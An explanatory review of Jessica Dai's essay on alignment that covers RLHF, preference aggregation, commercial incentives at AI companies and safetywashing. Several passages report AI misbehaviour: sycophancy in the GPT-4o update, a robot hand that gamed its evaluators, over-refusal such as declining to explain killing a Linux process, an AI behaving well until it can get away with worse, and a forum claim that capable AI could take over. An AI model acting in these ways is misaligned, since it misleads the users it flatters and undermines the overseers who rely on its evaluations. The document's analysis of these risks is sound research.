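# Jessica Dai's "The Artificiality of Alignment": its arguments and reception

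## The essay, the debate it entered and the response it drew

*The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), by Jessica Dai, is an essay about the methods artificial intelligence (AI) companies use to make their systems behave well. Dai was then a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. She writes mainly about OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Both companies have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they call their work on preventing this "alignment". Dai thinks they are mostly solving the older problem of building a product people will pay for.

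### Dai, Reboot and the date of the essay

Dai came to the subject from algorithmic fairness, the study of whether statistical systems treat some groups worse than others and what designers can do about it. ACMI Lab's *Jessica Dai*, a profile from her undergraduate years at Brown University, gives fairness as her main topic and lists a 2021 conference paper with Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton. It also mentions an interest in robustness and interpretability, which safety researchers consider part of their own field. At Brown she spent a year on the Socially Responsible Computing program, which brings the social effects of technology into computer science teaching. In an interview with Reboot, she says that year helped shape her view that Reboot should complement a technical curriculum.

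Reboot is a community and publisher that Dai and her friend Jasmine Sun started in April 2020, at first to hold online author events for new books. It publishes a newsletter of essays, reviews and interviews, and a print magazine called *Kernel*. In *Brown CS Alums Reclaim Techno-Optimism With Reboot* (2021), Dai recalls reading books on the corrosive power of technology with horror and startup books with a thrill of optimism. She complains that talk about "tech ethics" drifts towards pessimism, and says it would be a mistake to write off technology altogether. The newsletter had just over 900 subscribers at the time.

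Dai must have finished the essay after Meta released the language model Llama 2 in July 2023, because a footnote in the Reboot version mentions the model. The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI founded by researchers at Stanford's AI laboratory, republished the same text with a credit to Reboot at the top. A summary on another website, also titled *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), dates The Gradient's version to 7 October 2023.

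### Alignment and the quarrel over AI risk

In mid-2023, the public could pay to use ChatGPT and Claude, and the mainstream press was reporting that the successors of such systems might end the human race. Dai opens with her irritation at this coverage. She had seen the *New Yorker* uncritically print "foom", a sound effect from children's cartoons that some researchers use for the sudden leap past human ability they expect AI to make. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring the world to speak to governments and journalists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, told the *New York Times* that alignment was a technical problem.

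Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The research community associated with this worry is called AI safety. Many of its members belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Dai points out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's influential career adviser, ranked technical alignment work above every other path. Another community, AI ethics, studies the harms and injustices of systems already in use. Dai mentions a typical case, an algorithm that might reduce the number of people in jail but leave racial disparities unchanged. The two communities overlap, and neither name fits very well, since concern for future generations is also an ethical view and a wrongful jailing is also a safety failure.

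The two sides were also at odds. Critics on the ethics side thought speculation about extinction drew attention away from people whom algorithms were already hurting. Many on the safety side thought bias in present systems was a real problem but a small one compared with the risk of extinction. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* admitted that alignment was the "weirder" concern and slow to explain to outsiders. The same writer urged the two sides to bargain, since their differences, though real, "shouldn't lead to constant fighting".

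The meaning of "alignment" was also unsettled. Broadly, it means making an AI system behave in line with the wishes of some person or group, or with some set of values, but people disagree about whose wishes or which values those should be. In the interview that Dai quotes, Bostrom takes them to be the wishes of the people who build the system. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, offered a more exact definition in 2018, under the name of intent alignment: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do," where A is the AI and H is its human operator. Under this definition, an AI that misjudges the world and fails its operator can still be aligned, because it only has to try. An AI that helps someone commit forgery can also be aligned, because the definition sets no condition on what H wants.

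Dai grants that this narrower wording makes the problem more tractable, and she distrusts it for that reason. It works only when someone's intent is known and uncontested, and that someone is not a villain. Jasmine Sun wrote on jasmi.news in 2025 that H is, in practice, usually the developer. The research literature has also done little to settle what "human values" would be if they took the operator's place. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values.

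### The thesis and the arguments for it

Dai argues that alignment, as the leading companies practise it, is better suited to making products than to preventing catastrophe, and that public excitement over AI's power helps create the conditions for catastrophe. She supports these claims with arguments about money, technique and public discussion.

Dai's argument about money starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's need to sell things. She calls their pursuit of revenue the "financial sidequest", after the video-game word for a task off the main route. In her view, revenue need not determine every decision, but it will always be at least one of the aims that shape what an AI company builds. Values that make a chatbot generally useful are easier to specify than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and the companies have a commercial reason to settle for the easier task.

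Dai criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human judgements, scores highly. She also criticises Anthropic's variant, in which an AI guided by written principles supplies judgements. Both companies use such methods to make their chatbots "helpful, harmless, honest". Dai argues that this teaches a chatbot to sound good but doesn't change the underlying capabilities that people feared in the first place.

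The last argument concerns delegation, the practice of letting an algorithm make consequential decisions or control resources. Dai argues that AI could cause extinction only in a society that had already delegated a great deal, for example by giving an AI system access to the power grid. She adds that loud warnings about AI's abilities also advertise those abilities, and so encourage the delegation that would make the warnings come true. She calls the extinction argument "critihype", a word for criticism that repeats and amplifies what a technology's makers claim about its power.

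Dai does not think that engineers can repair this alone. She points readers to political science, history, Black studies and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision), and to civil society organisations and activist groups, which have decades or even centuries of experience in bringing about material change. She took up some of this work herself. ML Anthology's *Dai, Jessica* lists a 2024 workshop paper with Eve Fleisig that relates social choice theory to RLHF, and a 2025 paper on finding systemic harms through individuals' reports. She thanks all three of her coauthors on the second paper, Paula Gradu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht, for helping to shape the essay.

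### What Dai concedes

Dai's essay is less hostile than its thesis might suggest. She calls the new models "very, very, cool" and says it would be disingenuous to deny that they are useful and powerful. She sees nothing intrinsically wrong with building products, and she finds helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty reasonable aims for a chatbot, at least until somebody proposes something better. She does not accuse the companies' staff of bad faith. She believes most people at OpenAI are genuinely interested in the technical work and its effects on society, but argues that an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members. If anything, this concession makes her position harder to attack, because proving that alignment researchers are sincere would not count against it.

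Dai does not ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their work. She considers alignment research difficult and worth pursuing, and thinks its methods may yet help with concrete harms. She allows that the companies might both sell a product and prevent a disaster, though she thinks it quite plausible that they won't. Her claim is that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Because this describes a tendency, neither one good piece of safety research from these companies nor one cynical product launch would settle whether it is true.

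Dai's target is also narrower than the title suggests. She concentrates on OpenAI and Anthropic because they owned the most powerful models and spoke more seriously about superintelligence than other companies selling such models. In a footnote she sets aside large parts of safety research, including interpretability (how models work inside), robustness (good performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and monitoring (watching for malicious inputs). Dai writes that many people who fear extinction also strongly criticize the two companies and raise similar concerns about their focus on products. Some of them share her doubt that training on preferences reaches a model's deeper abilities. Her case therefore concerns one family of methods at two companies, and extending it to alignment research in general would take further argument.

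### The response

Few people responded in writing, and most of those who did were friendly. The Gradient's republication of the essay is probably the strongest sign of approval, since Dai had first published it in a newsletter she had cofounded and used to edit.

One reader commenting on the Reboot version thanked Dai for an overview of a confusing field. Another called it a nice essay but was more pessimistic than Dai. This reader wrote that alignment cannot be solved as long as more than one human desires power, because people are not aligned with one another and will use AI for their own ends. At most, the reader argued, people can reduce the risk, and even that requires a much better understanding of the principles of statistical learning. Dai, by contrast, thinks the research problems are worth pursuing. The reader's objection has some force against intent alignment, since an AI that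 faithfully serves its operator will serve a power-hungry operator too. It has less force against the broader sense of alignment, under which people might align a system with rules that rivals have agreed on, as they do with courts.

The blogger Doug Belshaw, in *AIs and alignment with human values*, called the essay "fantastic" and singled out the delegation argument, admiring how Dai ties the fear of superhuman AI to a world in which people choose to hand over their decisions and their power grids. He compared those who fear AI to cryptocurrency enthusiasts who imagined everything on a blockchain, and took Dai to mean that the fearful are "actually advocating" a world run by algorithms. That goes further than Dai, who describes an effect of the warnings and attributes a motive only to the companies, in what she labels the cynical reading of Altman's tour.

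Sun included the essay in a reading list at the end of her 2025 piece on jasmi.news, as a treatment of alignment that emphasises "the role of sociopolitical power". She said the list contained perspectives she had found helpful, whether or not she agreed with them. Sun is Dai's cofounder and has been her friend since middle school, so the listing is hardly independent evidence of the essay's reach.

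Dai's sentence about product development in disguise also appears in a scholarly review of criticisms of alignment by Smart and colleagues, some of whom work at Google Research and Google DeepMind. (They date the essay 2025, though the sentence is in the 2023 text.) They quote the sentence to represent a criticism and do not test it. Their own survey is more relevant to Dai's question of which values a model should follow, and whose. They started from four highly cited papers, including those in which OpenAI and Anthropic described training chatbots on human feedback, and collected 576 papers that cited them. After discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Most of these left "values" undefined and used preferences as a stand-in. Some of that reliance on preferences must come from the choice of starting papers, because papers that cite the founding work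 on learning from preferences will tend to be about preferences, but that choice does less to explain the missing definitions.

The only direct objection on record comes from LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about extinction write. Someone posted a link to the essay there, with long extracts, and recommended it as an interesting perspective from "AI ethics/fairness". A commenter rejected Dai's delegation argument, writing that a sufficiently capable AI "takes over the world on its own just fine" and needs neither trust nor consent. On this view, the danger depends on the chance that some team somewhere builds the wrong piece of software on any given day, not on how many people rely on AI. The commenter expected humanity to lose control of its future within five years. This objection challenges the premise Dai's argument most depends on, that catastrophe requires delegation. But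 the comment is only a few sentences long, and the commenter does not explain how a program that nobody has put in charge of anything would get the means to take over.

No alignment researcher appears to have published a dedicated reply to the essay. The more developed objections to Dai's arguments come from people who set out their positions independently of it.

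## What training on human preferences can and cannot do

### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF starts with a base model, a language model that has been trained on an enormous amount of text to continue it. As Dai notes in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a base model may answer a question well but spew obscenities while doing so. Nobody can write a formula that scores good conversation, but most people can choose the better of two answers, and RLHF uses those choices to train the model.

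*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps. First, the chatbot writes answers to a set of prompts, usually in pairs, and human evaluators pick the better answer in each pair. Second, the developers train another model, the preference model, to give answers numerical scores that fit those choices. Third, the chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, because without one the chatbot often learns to produce nonsense that scores well.

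The scores and the choices are usually connected by the Bradley–Terry model, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write as follows:

p(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, so the formula gives a probability of 7.39/10.11, or about 73%, that evaluators will choose a. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference between the scores matters. In training, the developers already have the evaluators' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable.

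In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant, an AI compares answers for harmlessness and humans compare them for helpfulness. Dai writes that a human decides which response is "more HHH" for ChatGPT and an AI decides for Claude, which leaves out the human comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that Anthropic had already trained on human judgements of helpfulness. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer using a written principle and rewrite the answer. They trained a model on the rewritten answers and used it to produce pairs of new answers. An AI then chose the less harmful answer in each pair, again following a principle. The researchers trained one preference model on both these choices and human comparisons for helpfulness.

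People therefore still judged helpfulness, and the AI judged only harmlessness. The correction barely weakens Dai's argument, because her objections apply to both human and AI judges. Somebody has to choose the principles, and an AI that compares two pieces of writing can base its judgment only on the writing.

### Whose values

Dai asks which values a preference model should represent, and whose. Researchers at Anthropic chose the words helpful, honest and harmless "because they are simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. Dai wonders why a company should settle on these three and on its own way of applying them. She suspects that companies find it easier to take "a fuzzy average" of people's interpretations than to deal with disagreement.

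Later evidence supports Dai on who chooses a model's aims. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All six pursued some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. (Truthfulness often replaces honesty because researchers can check a model's statements but not its beliefs.) Chalkidis concludes that development teams most likely chose these aims on their employers' behalf, though he found no statement about this for three of the six families. OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that the model reflected their own preferences and so, by proxy, OpenAI's. They also hired about 40 contractors to compare answers, and screened them partly for agreement with the researchers.

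Chalkidis found that companies rarely explain what should happen when the aims conflict. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. His survey can only cover what companies publish, and they have published less about these choices with each generation of models, so they may have considered conflicts that their documents don't address. Anthropic is a partial exception. Its published constitution for Claude borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and includes instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. But Bai and colleagues had admitted in a footnote that they chose their original principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger group should rework them.

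In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) object that these three words are vague. Anthropic's early work on RLHF left crowdworkers to interpret them "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that this gives workers a reason to guess what their mostly Western employers want, whatever their own views. If so, some disagreement is lost before anyone averages the workers' judgments. They also show how the three aims conflict. A model trained heavily for harmlessness may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. The critique is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it identifies a way the method can go wrong but not how often it does.

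Training on human preferences usually averages over people who disagree. Casper and colleagues collected figures from three earlier projects, in which evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise. If six out of ten evaluators prefer answer a to answer b, the Bradley–Terry formula scores a about 0.4 points higher. It would give the same gap if all ten were undecided and each chose a 60% of the time. Either way, reinforcement learning then favours a for everybody, including, in the first case, the four who preferred b.

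This is a real fault, but it matters more for fairness than for preventing catastrophe. People who disagree about a political joke would mostly agree that a chatbot should not help anyone build a biological weapon, and where evaluators agree, averaging their preferences does no harm. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone who deploys a general AI system has to choose some principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden. In practice, the principles often did stay hidden. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that companies had generally neither released their preference models nor evaluated them rigorously, even though values enter the system through these models.

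### Dai's work on combining preferences

Dai later studied the averaging problem with Fleisig. They point out that a preference model has a harder task than an election. Voters in an election can each rank a fixed list of candidates, but a preference model has to score answers nobody has seen yet, using the choices of people who each saw a small sample. Dai and Fleisig divide this task into generalising, which means predicting how the same people would judge new answers, and aggregating, which means deciding what score an answer should get when people disagree. They found that RLHF research had focused almost exclusively on generalising, which would be reasonable only if evaluators had no serious disagreements.

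Dai and Fleisig then adapt some standards from voting theory. One is unanimity: if everyone in a population prefers one answer to another by some margin, the preference model should too, even when neither answer appeared in training. Arrow's theorem, proved in 1951, shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Dai and Fleisig argue that the conditions worth insisting on depend on the decision, and they warn against the common conclusion that the theorem makes direct public input hopeless.

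How to combine different people's preferences is still an open problem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write that RLHF, still the standard approach, "largely sidesteps this question". They propose methods that maximise people's total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and illustrate them with real preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. They assume that each person values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features. A planner must still decide how much harm to allow and how much weight to give each person, so Dai's question about who chooses applies to those decisions too.

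In later work, Dai found a different weakness, which would remain even if everyone agreed. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a base model as a collection of strategies, called circuits. Post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, teaches the model which circuit to use for each query. The paper treats each query as a voter and each circuit as a candidate. Earlier researchers had shown that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that, with three candidates, gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

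The numbers below follow the pattern of an example in the paper. The model cannot tell three queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

RLHF picks A, although C is worth more in total. C is a close second on the first two queries and does tolerably well on the third, where A fails completely. But an evaluator comparing A with C on the first query reports only that A is better, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.9.

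Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any base model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor of at least a constant times √m, where m is the number of circuits. The result holds even with unlimited, error-free rankings.

An answer that wins 99% of the time is presumably better by a wider margin than one that wins 60%, but Zhao and colleagues argue that for the Bradley–Terry formula to solve the problem, developers would have to know in advance exactly how inconsistency relates to strength of preference. They add that under some plausible relations the problem would remain. As a more practical remedy, they propose asking evaluators for a few numerical scores as well as rankings. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of m.

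The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but not that ordinary training runs into one. Zhao and colleagues think the problem mostly affects reasoning. A model that backtracks, checking and revising its work as it goes, resembles strategy C because it does well across many problems, but its answers often lose to cleaner ones in side-by-side comparisons. For each of 50 questions, they asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human evaluator, to choose between two correct answers, only one of which backtracked. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

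They think RLHF has been comparatively successful at safety training, so the theorem does not prove the essay's claim that RLHF is poorly suited to averting catastrophe. The theorem also does not address Dai's other objection, because it assumes that evaluators always recognise the better answer.

### Sounding good and being good

Dai calls RLHF a "surface- or UI-level" fix in the main text, but she is more careful in a footnote. There she writes that training does change the model, but only toward what the preference model captures, which is how a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot sounds. She thinks this explains why chatbots are so wordy, deferential and apologetic. She notices the same emphasis on how a chatbot sounds in Anthropic's principles, which include choosing the response that "indicates" that the AI's goals are aligned with humanity's wellbeing.

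Dai's example is weaker than her argument. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT invented "Mei Ling" and Claude "Mei Chen", and both characters were shy, studious, diligent and chafing at their parents' high expectations. One prompt to each chatbot shows very little. Dai reports no repeated trials, no comparison with the base models, and no descriptions of students from other backgrounds, and a request with so few details invites a stock character. The example also fits her point poorly. She wanted to show that a chatbot trained to avoid slurs may still contain stereotypes internally, but here the stereotype appeared in the output, which shows at most that training had not removed all stereotypes from the chatbots' responses.

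The argument also applies to some tasks more than others. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent has done the harmless thing, whatever its internal representations are. But when evaluators cannot check the work, they may approve output that only sounds good. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of its movements. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because that looked like grasping in a flat image. They also cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

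Safety researchers had found this problem independently of Dai. Casper and colleagues, many of them safety researchers, wrote that preference models learn "human approval instead of human benefit". They cited a 2021 warning that models might pander to their evaluators' biases, which is usually called sycophancy.

The clearest real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.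 In its first explanation, quoted in a post on its community forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The testing failed for much the same reason as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its own guidelines for models included avoiding it. It trusted the users and released the update. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had predicted that if developers use approval both to train a model and to test it, the training and the testing will tend to fail together.

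The episode is strong evidence that a model can learn to win approval at its users' expense, but weaker evidence against RLHF as such. OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause, and it said that a different balance of rewards had previously restrained the flattery. The episode also counts against the word "surface", because the update changed what ChatGPT encouraged people to do and could lead them into rash decisions, which is not a user interface problem. Dai makes her argument better in her footnote, where she says that training does change the model's behaviour, towards whatever evaluators reward.

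### How training has changed since 2023

In mathematics and programming, developers now often reward a model without a human judge, when a program passes its tests, a proof checker accepts a proof, or an exam answer matches the key. Zhao and colleagues credit these verifiable rewards with the greatest recent advances in reasoning, using software tools and working as agents. Wherever a reliable check exists, such rewards answer much of the "sounds good" objection, because an answer's tone does not affect whether it passes. But no automatic check exists for good advice or tactful honesty, and Zhao and colleagues note that trip planning and creative writing still need human evaluators.

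Zhao and colleagues also report a growing consensus that post-training mostly reinforces abilities a model already has from initial training. This supports Dai's remark that RLHF does not change fundamental capabilities. But the same is true of training with verifiable rewards, which has made models far more capable in practice. A method can therefore have large effects without creating new abilities.

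Developers have also begun to train models to reason about written rules before they answer, a technique called deliberative alignment. Chalkidis compares it to Constitutional AI because the training examples come from models rather than people, but in deliberative alignment the examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. This partly addresses Dai's complaint about appearances, since the training covers how a model reaches an answer as well as how the answer reads. But the reasoning is also text, and a judge may mistake a plausible argument for a sound one.

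The rules are now more public. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are still recognisable among them. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, is close to Christiano's idea of an AI that tries to do what its operator wants.

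This publicly answers Dai's question about which values, but they are still OpenAI's values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, OpenAI had said it wanted AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps people understand the AI, but does less to help them shape it.

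In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Dai's question about values matters most in those cases, because they are where people disagree most. Training may also fail to instill a written value. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new document and that it was exploring new training methods. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

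## Whether commercial incentives decide what counts as alignment

### The argument in steps

Dai never numbers her argument about money, but in *The Artificiality of Alignment* it runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic sell products, so revenue is always one of the aims behind their decisions.
2. An organisation's aims differ from its members' motives, so sincere researchers do not cancel the commercial aim.
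3. The alignment methods these companies favour are also very well suited to improving products.
4. That fit is too neat to be chance, and commercial incentives explain it.
5. Making a product that people will buy is a different task from preventing a catastrophe.
6. The public therefore cannot rely on these companies to prevent one.

Few people would dispute the second step. A hospital chain with kind nurses still pursues revenue. The other steps need evidence. Dai allows that a company might manage both tasks, so her argument cannot show that these companies will fail. At most, it gives the public a reason to want an outside check on them.

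### Companies with something to sell

Most of Dai's evidence about money came from the companies' own websites. OpenAI's "Customer Stories" page had the screenshots, customer quotations and famous names that any startup would use. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over concerns about its turn towards profit, yet Anthropic also had a glossy product page, advertised Claude as helpful, harmless and honest, and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. Nobody disputed that both companies sell products, and this evidence doesn't show that selling them changed any research decision.

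A footnote on corporate structure supports the argument better. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted unusual legal forms that might restrain the profit motive, but Dai thought the restraints were weak. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but only its stockholders could sue it for neglecting that purpose. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could still take out $1 billion.

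OpenAI has since dropped the cap on returns. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. This supports Dai, because a nonprofit also controlled the old company, so nothing replaced the cap.

Anthropic's case is more mixed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and generally elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share that pays them nothing. Outside investors therefore cannot simply vote for higher profits, which counts against a crude version of Dai's argument. But the arrangement permits restraint without requiring it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026),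 reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The sums are also now too large to call a "sidequest". Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and says Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total. He also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments probably matter most here, because a company with such large bills to pay has to keep selling, whatever its founders would prefer.

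Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the warning is brief and that Anthropic plays down what it would give up for safety. This doesn't settle whether commercial incentives decide what counts as alignment, because companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes them a poor guide to priorities. Mowshowitz finds the business plan more telling. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and it will adopt most of its own proposals for pacing the most powerful models only if the whole industry does. This supports Dai's argument, because competition limits how cautious the company will be. Revenue is clearly a powerful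 aim at Anthropic, but it does not decide everything the company does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz also credits it with taking bold stands and with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost".

### Where RLHF came from

The weakest step in Dai's argument is the claim that alignment methods fit products too neatly for it to be chance, because the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had no chatbot to sell. Dai's joke that focus groups were the original "reinforcement learning with human feedback" does describe the method fairly, since both ask people which version they like better.

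Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment Dai quotes, gave his own account of how RLHF developed in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), several months before her essay appeared. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing it with feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

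Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough. He thought it might fail when people cannot judge the consequences of an AI's actions, or when an AI behaves well only until it can get away with something worse, and he had more elaborate methods in mind for those cases. But most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train an AI on expensive human judgements, and he wanted to show them that it could work. So commerce does not explain why RLHF exists. Its commercial usefulness is no coincidence, though, because a method for getting systems to do what people ask ought to help both sales and safety.

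Some people in AI safety argued that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

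A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought the better underlying model, the conversational format and easy public access mattered more. Their views moved closer during the exchange, with Christiano guessing that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks and the commenter guessing eight to sixteen. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a product without RLHF that had behaved so badly it seemed commercially unviable, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

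If Christiano is right that companies could have made much the same product by imitation, Dai exaggerates when she calls RLHF "almost exactly tailored to build better products". If his critic is right, RLHF suits commercial products as closely as she thinks, and people worried about catastrophe created it. Christiano also warned against any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, which is close to Dai's complaint.

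Her best answer to this history is that commercial incentives can determine how widely a method is used even if they didn't lead to its invention. Many ideas for alignment compete for staff and computing power, and a company will tend to scale up the ones that make money. Her phrase about alignment work that "turns into" product development fits this reading well, as does the history of RLHF at OpenAI, where a group from Christiano's team split off to put the method into production. Soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had matched one with 175 billion. A company would want that result even if it had no concern about extinction.

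Christiano also gives a technical explanation. He had expected his more ambitious methods to start working on the mid-sized models of the time, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Companies may therefore have scaled up RLHF because it was the first method that worked. Profit and technical readiness both favoured RLHF, so its success is not evidence of which mattered more. Separating their effects would require looking at safety work that does little for sales or harms them.

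### Safety scores that track capability

A year after Dai's essay, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measured how far the field's own safety tests separated safety from general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to make the combined scores differ as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

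They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
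|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the conversational answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's favoured answer | −66.8% |
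| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for Dai's argument because they measure roughly what RLHF trains for. They correlated with capability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average.

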